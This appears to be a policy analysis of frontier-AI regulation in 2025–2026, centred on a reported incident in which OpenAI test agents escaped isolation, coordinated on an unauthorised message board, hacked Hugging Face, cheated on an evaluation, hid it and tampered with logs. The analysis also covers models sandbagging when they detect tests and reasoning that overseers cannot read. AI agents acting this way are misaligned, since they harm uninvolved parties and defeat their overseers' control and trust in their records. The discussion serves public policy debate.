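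The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It did so partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Parliament and the member states agreed to the delay. The duties for frontier models kept their original dates, so the delay affects protections for people such as job applicants more than it affects efforts to prevent a loss of control of AI.

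California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or of at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked experts for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which leaves out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the limit on releases.

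New York also weakened an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the fines by 90%.

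| Law | What the largest developers must do | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
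| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

Legislatures in three places adopted these binding rules for frontier developers before any AI disaster, largely on expert advice, which is evidence that governments can act without one. But the two American laws mainly require companies to follow their own frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. A $1 million fine is also small compared with what OpenAI probably spent on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

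Europe's law is stronger. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $900 million, and the Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market. But the Commission couldn't use these powers against model developers until August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Models already on sale when the law's duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

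### The model that changed the White House's mind

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it didn't plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a model as capable.

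In response, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said that the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Such an order would have created a licensing system, but the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked Hassett on social media, and the idea went no further.

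A source told Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that a testing framework was already under way before Mythos, but it covered AI that government bodies would use themselves. Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* and O'Brien both trace the order to Mythos.

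Mythos was therefore a warning that caused no harm, and it prompted action from an administration that had spent its first year undoing its predecessor's AI safety measures. This is evidence against the view that politicians respond only to deaths. But the order deals only with hacking. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so the same progress could produce other dangerous abilities that the order doesn't cover.

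### What Executive Order 14409 says

Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. It gives agencies 30 days to strengthen their networks, sets up the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 covers frontier models, and gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score to be a "covered frontier model", and the order gives no threshold. A model's size and other dangers don't count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

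A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Just Security points out that the 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release as many news reports said, and that the partners might then keep their privileged access indefinitely. The order doesn't specify what happens if the reviewers find something alarming, and it gives them no power to delay a release.

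The order also states that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this as one of the order's main provisions. The clause only stops officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. Congress could still create such a scheme, a later order could replace this one, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched.

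The administration was using other powers, or at least its influence, all along. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, May 2026) describes how the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that by 9 July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies therefore have reasons to cooperate even though the order makes cooperation voluntary.

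The Congressional Research Service says the review could fail if developers decline to take part, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not asked for any for the clearinghouse. CSIS doubts that developers will behave much differently, since the main ones had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Agencies finished the review framework in August.

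### From 90 days to 30

Trump was supposed to sign an earlier version on 21 May with technology executives around him, but he called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Kahn reports that Sacks feared a voluntary review would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

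The industry was divided over the order, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Many of Trump's allies also supported it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had written to him that week asking for the government to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters for the Future of Life Institute, 79% wanted government testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block a model that threatened national security.

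Twelve days later Trump signed almost the same text without a ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the draft, which would have let the government see a model up to 90 days before its release to partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found only one other notable change, a formal role for the commerce secretary, and reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and with pushing for the clause on licensing. Both features were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, though Sacks may have won those arguments while officials were writing it.

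The shorter window is a loss for testers, though a smaller one than the reaction to it suggests. Companies were releasing models every few weeks, so a developer that volunteered for a 90-day review would have fallen behind one that didn't, and might soon have stopped volunteering. For people who think government action is needed now, the cancellation is more worrying than the shorter window, because a few phone calls stopped a text that officials from several departments had negotiated for weeks. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), written by two law professors, describes the draft as about as mild as a serious response could be. It warns that opposing careful rules now will lead to panicked and indiscriminate ones later.

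Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought Trump's order was a step in the right direction, but he worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government punish companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the order, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Warner was right about the direction, but Biden's order compelled developers to report their own test results on several dangers, while Trump's invites them to let the government test for one.

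### How much evidence to wait for

Much of the opposition to early rules rests on the principle that governments should regulate demonstrated harms, but that principle evidently doesn't settle which risks qualify. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed SB 1047 partly because it concentrated on existential threats and neglected "demonstrable" risks, by which she meant misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. A year later, the Commerce Department told CAISI to study "demonstrable risks" and meant hacking and weapons.

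Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a more careful argument in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. They argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are guesses, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, and that a government owes people better reasons than guesses for restricting their freedom. The forecasts behind AI 2040 support this complaint, since they differ widely on the chance of a takeover.

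In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to calls for this kind of caution. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide which of their systems' failures to study and publish. Researchers can measure some harms, such as biased hiring decisions, much more easily than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s asked for more research to delay regulation. They conclude that the first rules should produce evidence, and list 15 aims, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

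The history of tobacco shows that a call for more evidence can be dishonest, but not that this one is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't sell AI models. The argument for rules that produce evidence is stronger, because without them nobody can get the data needed to justify other rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly consist of such rules. But Casper and his co-authors don't settle how bad the evidence must look before a government restricts anything, and a company could meet all 15 of their aims while developing AI as fast as before.

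The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent harm. Because capabilities can jump suddenly, strong evidence may arrive only shortly before the harm.

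The dilemma is much less severe for cheap measures. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, and compulsory testing would halve its probability at a cost of $1 billion. The testing is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A halt to training that cost $2 trillion and also halved the probability would be worth it only if the chance were above 40%. The case for testing therefore doesn't need a precise forecast, and the objection that probabilities are unreliable is strongest against the halt. Congress used a fairly low standard of proof in its 1977 law on the ozone layer.

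### Rules that wait for a capability

Another way around the dilemma is to agree on a rule now that takes effect only when a stated capability appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that finds its model can do this must make sure that customers can't easily get such help from it. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach that point can still agree on the rule, because a sceptic gives up very little if the capability never comes. The companies' safety frameworks work this way. Executive Order 14409 also uses a capability trigger, a score on the NSA's test, but reaching that score leads only to an invitation, not a requirement.

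Such a rule works only as well as its test. Lawmakers have usually counted the computing operations used in training, as in Biden's order and the EU and California laws, because a developer knows that number before training starts. But the count is a crude guide to danger because, as Newsom said in objecting to SB 1047, a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A capability test measures the right thing, but it can't be run until the model exists. The model may also do worse on purpose if it can tell it is being tested, and the 2026 edition of Bengio's report found that models were getting better at recognizing tests. Whoever sets the threshold can also raise it as models approach it.

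The order's review begins only when a developer is preparing to release a model, on the assumption that a model is safe until outsiders can use it. Mythos fitted that assumption, since Anthropic kept control of it and the danger was what other people might do with it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following month did not, because they did so while OpenAI was still testing them internally.

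## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the White House response

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It believed it had isolated them, but they got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company uninvolved in the test. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

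That motive is less sinister than a wish to escape, but not very reassuring. The agents attacked another company's computers because this looked like a way to get a better score, and agents with a different task might have found a reason to attack somebody else. OpenAI's review of its training pointed to the same problem. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but the next agents would still have had the same tendencies.

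*California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". It was close to the kind of warning people should hope for, because it revealed a larger danger without any reported injuries.

AI companies disclosed more incidents over the following months. OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July, the day before it traced the break-in to its own agents, five agents had built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to a passage quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed an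 incident, and one of OpenAI's disclosures concerned Medicare, the Australian government's health insurance scheme.

These disclosures made the warning harder to dismiss. Habryka had expected people to blame an AI incident on one company's evil chief executive, but by September three rival companies had admitted to the same kind of failure.

### Monitoring, and a framework nobody could read

*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident on 23 July, three days after OpenAI identified its agents as responsible. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to act. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could stop granting licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. The White House had no licences to withhold, because the June order had made its review of new models voluntary.

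Officials finished the framework for that review soon afterwards. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. This was 62 days after the June order, which is quick for a White House that delivered its policy on dangerous pathogens almost eleven months late. But the framework was already under way before the break-in, so it can't count as a response.

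The official gave no details of what the framework contained, and the White House still hadn't published it in September. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to get a harmless-looking score. But that doesn't justify withholding the rules around the test, such as who sees the results and what officials do about an alarming one. Outsiders couldn't check whether the framework covered models that a company was still testing internally, as OpenAI was in July. It probably didn't, because the order behind it deals with models approaching release. A developer could legally stay out of the framework, though doing so might antagonize the White House.

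### The order and the accord of 29 September

The White House's main response came ten weeks after OpenAI traced the break-in. On 29 September Trump had lunch with AI industry leaders, signed an executive order and announced an agreement with six companies.

The order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order was more binding than that day's safety agreement, because civil servants have to follow it, while companies only promised to follow the agreement.

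It might also do some harm, because if the government calls a spam filter "super intelligence", proposals to ban superintelligence will sound much sillier than they are. Nothing suggests that Trump intended this, and he seems to just like the name.

The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, deals with safety. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it, and no Chinese developer did.

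The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino sets out its four layers of controls:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
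- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them either way.

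The accord addresses the events of July better than the renaming might suggest. The June order dealt only with hacking and only with models near release, while the accord covers alignment and begins during training. By OpenAI's account, news of the message board didn't reach the leaders who needed it. Under the accord, the team that noticed the message board would have reported to a committee of directors, who would have had to make sure somebody acted.

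A New York Times report has since complicated OpenAI's account. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the newspaper reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. If so, the problem wasn't only that news failed to reach the company's leaders. A board committee could still help if its members were willing to overrule the executives, but those executives might have considerable influence over what the committee hears.

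The accord cannot force a company to stop a release. Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw in a company's controls shortly before the release of a model that should bring in $50 million a day. Fixing the flaw would take three weeks, and the delay would cost the company about $1 billion. Under the accord, the board committee should make sure that the company fixes the flaw, but if the committee lets the release go ahead first, the only consequence for the company is some loss of reputation if somebody finds out.

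Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The same day, Vice President Vance promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which he had wanted from them all along.

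At about the same time, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus for its share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks to their business, but the accord did not legally require Anthropic to reduce these risks.

### What the accord borrows from accounting

The four layers resemble the way large companies oversee their finances. Managers keep controls over the accounts, internal auditors test the controls, an outside firm audits the books, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them. Jay Clayton, whom Trump soon put in charge of AI policy, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates this system.

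The arrangement works reasonably well in finance, but a lot of law supports it. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, but they didn't prevent its collapse in an accounting scandal in December 2001. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months later. The Act created a body to inspect auditors and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audited. It also made executives certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

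AI auditors also lack an agreed standard for adequate control of an AI agent, whereas accountants can compare a company's books with detailed standards that other people wrote long ago. The companies' regular meetings might eventually produce such a standard. In the meantime, each company will choose its own auditor and largely decide what the auditor should look for.

INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, is perhaps the most favorable comparison for the AI companies. But they haven't agreed to share inspectors or show one another their grades, and no federal agency can shut them down as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a reactor.

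### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Wiles had rebuked Hassett over his licensing idea in May.

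Trump told the group to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", to protect Americans' interests and to improve their lives. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

But some of its members have their own powers. The FTC can sue companies that deceive the public, so it could conceivably sue one that advertised an outside audit and never had one. It also enforces antitrust law, which matters because the accord has competitors meeting regularly to agree on standards. The Trump administration is unlikely to prosecute companies for an agreement that the president signed, but his signature doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. None of the undertakings concerns how fast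 the companies develop AI, the subject on which Amodei had wanted legal protection.

The accord contained no dates for its first two months. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

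The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promise to form an internal team requires very little change at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have had safety teams for years. It could mean more at xAI, where the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If the accord improves anything quickly, it will probably be at the least careful of the six companies, where improvement would be most useful.

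Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The officials and companies at the December meeting also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

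| Step | Date in 2026 | Whom it obliges | Who checks | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the incident | 23 July | Nobody | The White House | Nothing |
| Framework for reviewing new models | 3 August | Nobody, since developers volunteer | Government testers, including CAISSI | No formal penalty |
| Order renaming AI | 29 September | Federal agencies | The White House | Discipline inside the government |
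| Accord with six companies | 29 September | The signatories, "morally" | The companies' own teams, auditors and directors | No formal penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | The officials on it | Trump and Wiles | No stated powers over companies |
| Deadlines for the accord | 3 December | The signatories, voluntarily | The companies' board committees, if they meet | No penalty |

### Who tests the models for the government

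An accord that depends on companies' own auditors would be easier to trust if a strong public agency could check the auditors' work. CAISSI is the obvious candidate, but a new director lasted only days in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also served as its acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

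That is very little money for the job, roughly a tenth of INPO's budget in 2010. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company might benefit from this, because customers are more likely to believe a clean result from a respected government agency than from a company's own staff, but that is not a good reason to reject sound advice.

In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, adds that the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.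 Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

Critics fear that the White House could now soften or suppress a finding that embarrasses the AI industry. Others think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Both could easily happen. The response to Mythos showed that this administration can act within weeks when senior officials are frightened, and a tester with direct access to Kratsios has a better chance of frightening them. But if those officials decide that a finding is inconvenient, outsiders may never learn of it.

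Publishing the results would ease most of the worry, even if the staff stayed where they are. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public and sets national safety standards. CAISSI could publish a summary without revealing how to misuse a model. This is plausible because it published reports until 2026.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, who co-chairs that council, had already welcomed the accord as a success and would be reviewing a policy he helped make.

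### Whether a release needs approval

The June order was meant to leave developers free to release their models, and neither the accord nor any order requires them to get federal permission. But the administration had already got both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to some of their models, so a developer with an unusually capable model would be unwise to release it over the White House's objections.

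The review is voluntary, but refusing it could still be expensive. Anthropic had already lost a government contract for refusing a different request, which was to loosen safety measures.

This comes close to requiring a licence for a few models, without the clear requirements and right of appeal that make licensing tolerable. A reactor owner knows roughly what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires and can challenge a refusal, but an AI developer doesn't know in advance which model will alarm the White House or what would satisfy it. The public doesn't learn what the officials found. The changes at CAISSI further blur the line between advice and permission, because the people who test a model may now report to the people who decide whether to pressure its developer. Sacks had a point when he worried that a voluntary review would turn into a licence, though the administration's informal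 pressure caused this as much as the order's text did.

The pressure also comes too late in development to prevent another break-in like the one in July. In each known case, the White House restricted who could use a model that the company had already built. It didn't stop anyone from training a model or from running agents on the company's own computers, which is what OpenAI was doing when its agents got out.

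### A reluctant government moves, or a new name for the same policy

The White House response was arguably fairly impressive. In May, Trump had called off even a mild order on voluntary testing. Ten weeks after OpenAI traced the break-in, he got six rival companies to sign an accord on monitoring alignment during training. He set up a task force five days later, and two months after that the task force had dates for the first steps. Few governments have put anything in writing faster after a warning that hurt nobody. The accord also applies to companies that hadn't had an incident, so officials evidently didn't treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

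Voluntary promises can also lead to rules. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on the safety and security of their models. About three months later, President Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of their safety tests. The accord refers to future laws, so it could lead to rules in the same way, and Congress could start with text that the companies have already accepted.

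The less flattering account is that agents escaped human control and the president responded by renaming the technology and asking its makers to act responsibly. Most of the details support this account. The framework that was supposed to test new models came from an order signed before the break-in, and the White House kept the framework secret. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", and by November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance. The task force's first duty is American leadership in AI. The one federal body with experience of testing these models had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings.

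The speed is also less impressive than it looks, because the White House skipped the work that usually makes binding rules slow. It didn't settle who must do what, or what happens to those who don't. By 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI identified its agents, none of these steps had given an AI developer a new legal duty.

So the administration seems to have understood the warning better than it acted on it. The accord identifies the right problem, which the June order did not, and its four layers would be a reasonable first draft of a law. But it is so far an inadequate response to the larger danger, because it relies on companies to restrain themselves under the same competitive pressure that led several of them to weaken their earlier pledges. All six may well hire auditors by 31 December, since they give up little by doing so. They will face a harder choice when an auditor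 reports that the controls on a new model don't work, and a rival is about to release an equally good model.

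## What Congress, the states and other governments did after the break-in

If an auditor finds that the controls on a new model don't work, only a law can reliably make the company hold the model back. Members of Congress proposed several such laws after the break-in at Hugging Face, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026. Meanwhile, California and an advocacy group took OpenAI to court, and the EU began using a law it had passed two years earlier.

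### Congress before the election

On 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Although *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as following the hack, Lieu and Moran had probably started earlier, because three days is very little time to write a bill and find a partner in the other party.

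Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, with Democrat Lori Trahan among his cosponsors. Work on this bill certainly began before the break-in, because the two had published a draft in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group had complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill covered any developer that had begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though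 it also gave the government an emergency power.

So Congress had proposals ready when the warning came, as Kingdon recommends in his account of policy windows, but little happened for seven weeks. Then on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that safeguards for superintelligence were lacking and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

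Two days later Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, announced an investigation of OpenAI. He gave it until 1 October to hand over internal communications and technical records, and complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators of the break-in too little access. His letter cited Coxon and Hubinger. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) adds that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that week to ban superintelligence.

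Senators also seemed close to introducing a bipartisan AI safety bill, possibly within a week, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. They were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

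Republican leaders were not interested. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" on 14 September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September, eight days after Coxon's announcement, the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Republican senator John Kennedy planned to ask his colleagues to pass a kill-switch bill without a vote, but his version would have let the companies control the switch. He thought anything broader would be impossible before the election, and probably in the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress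 meets.

On 29 September, the day Trump announced his accord with six companies, the senators leading the Senate talks on AI safety said they were stuck. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, said he was frustrated and that he and Democrat Amy Klobuchar still had no agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The hearing of 30 September

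Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI" the next day. Sam Altman declined an invitation to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its cybersecurity test. The 1,200 or so that found the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents found ways to cheat, then spent days trying to hide it, and even tried to interfere with the logs. AI incidents therefore look harder to investigate than the case of COVID-19's origin suggested, because investigators can't simply trust a developer's logs if the AI can alter them.

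Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots". When one of them asked how far AI was from reasoning in a form that humans can't read, he answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had seen an OpenAI model do some reasoning of this kind the year before, and he said nobody had a reliable way to monitor it. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public.

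The witnesses correctly told the senators that the problem was a general one with AI agents, and Hobbhahn recommended monitoring and independent evaluation during training, not just better network security. Hawley's own remedy was liability, or "if you break it, you pay for it". But liability does little to prevent disasters too large for a company to pay for.

### The election and the December bills

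In November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, reports that they were already preparing bills on product liability for AI companies and on the energy costs of data centres. He also links fear of the coming rules to the Nasdaq Composite's largest one-day loss ever. Investors evidently thought Congress might act, though a bill on electricity prices could hurt AI shares without making AI safer.

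On 19 November Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy outlined a bipartisan SAFE AI Act. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception", Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Trump had praised the industry's self-policing seven weeks earlier. A full draft of the act followed at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act.

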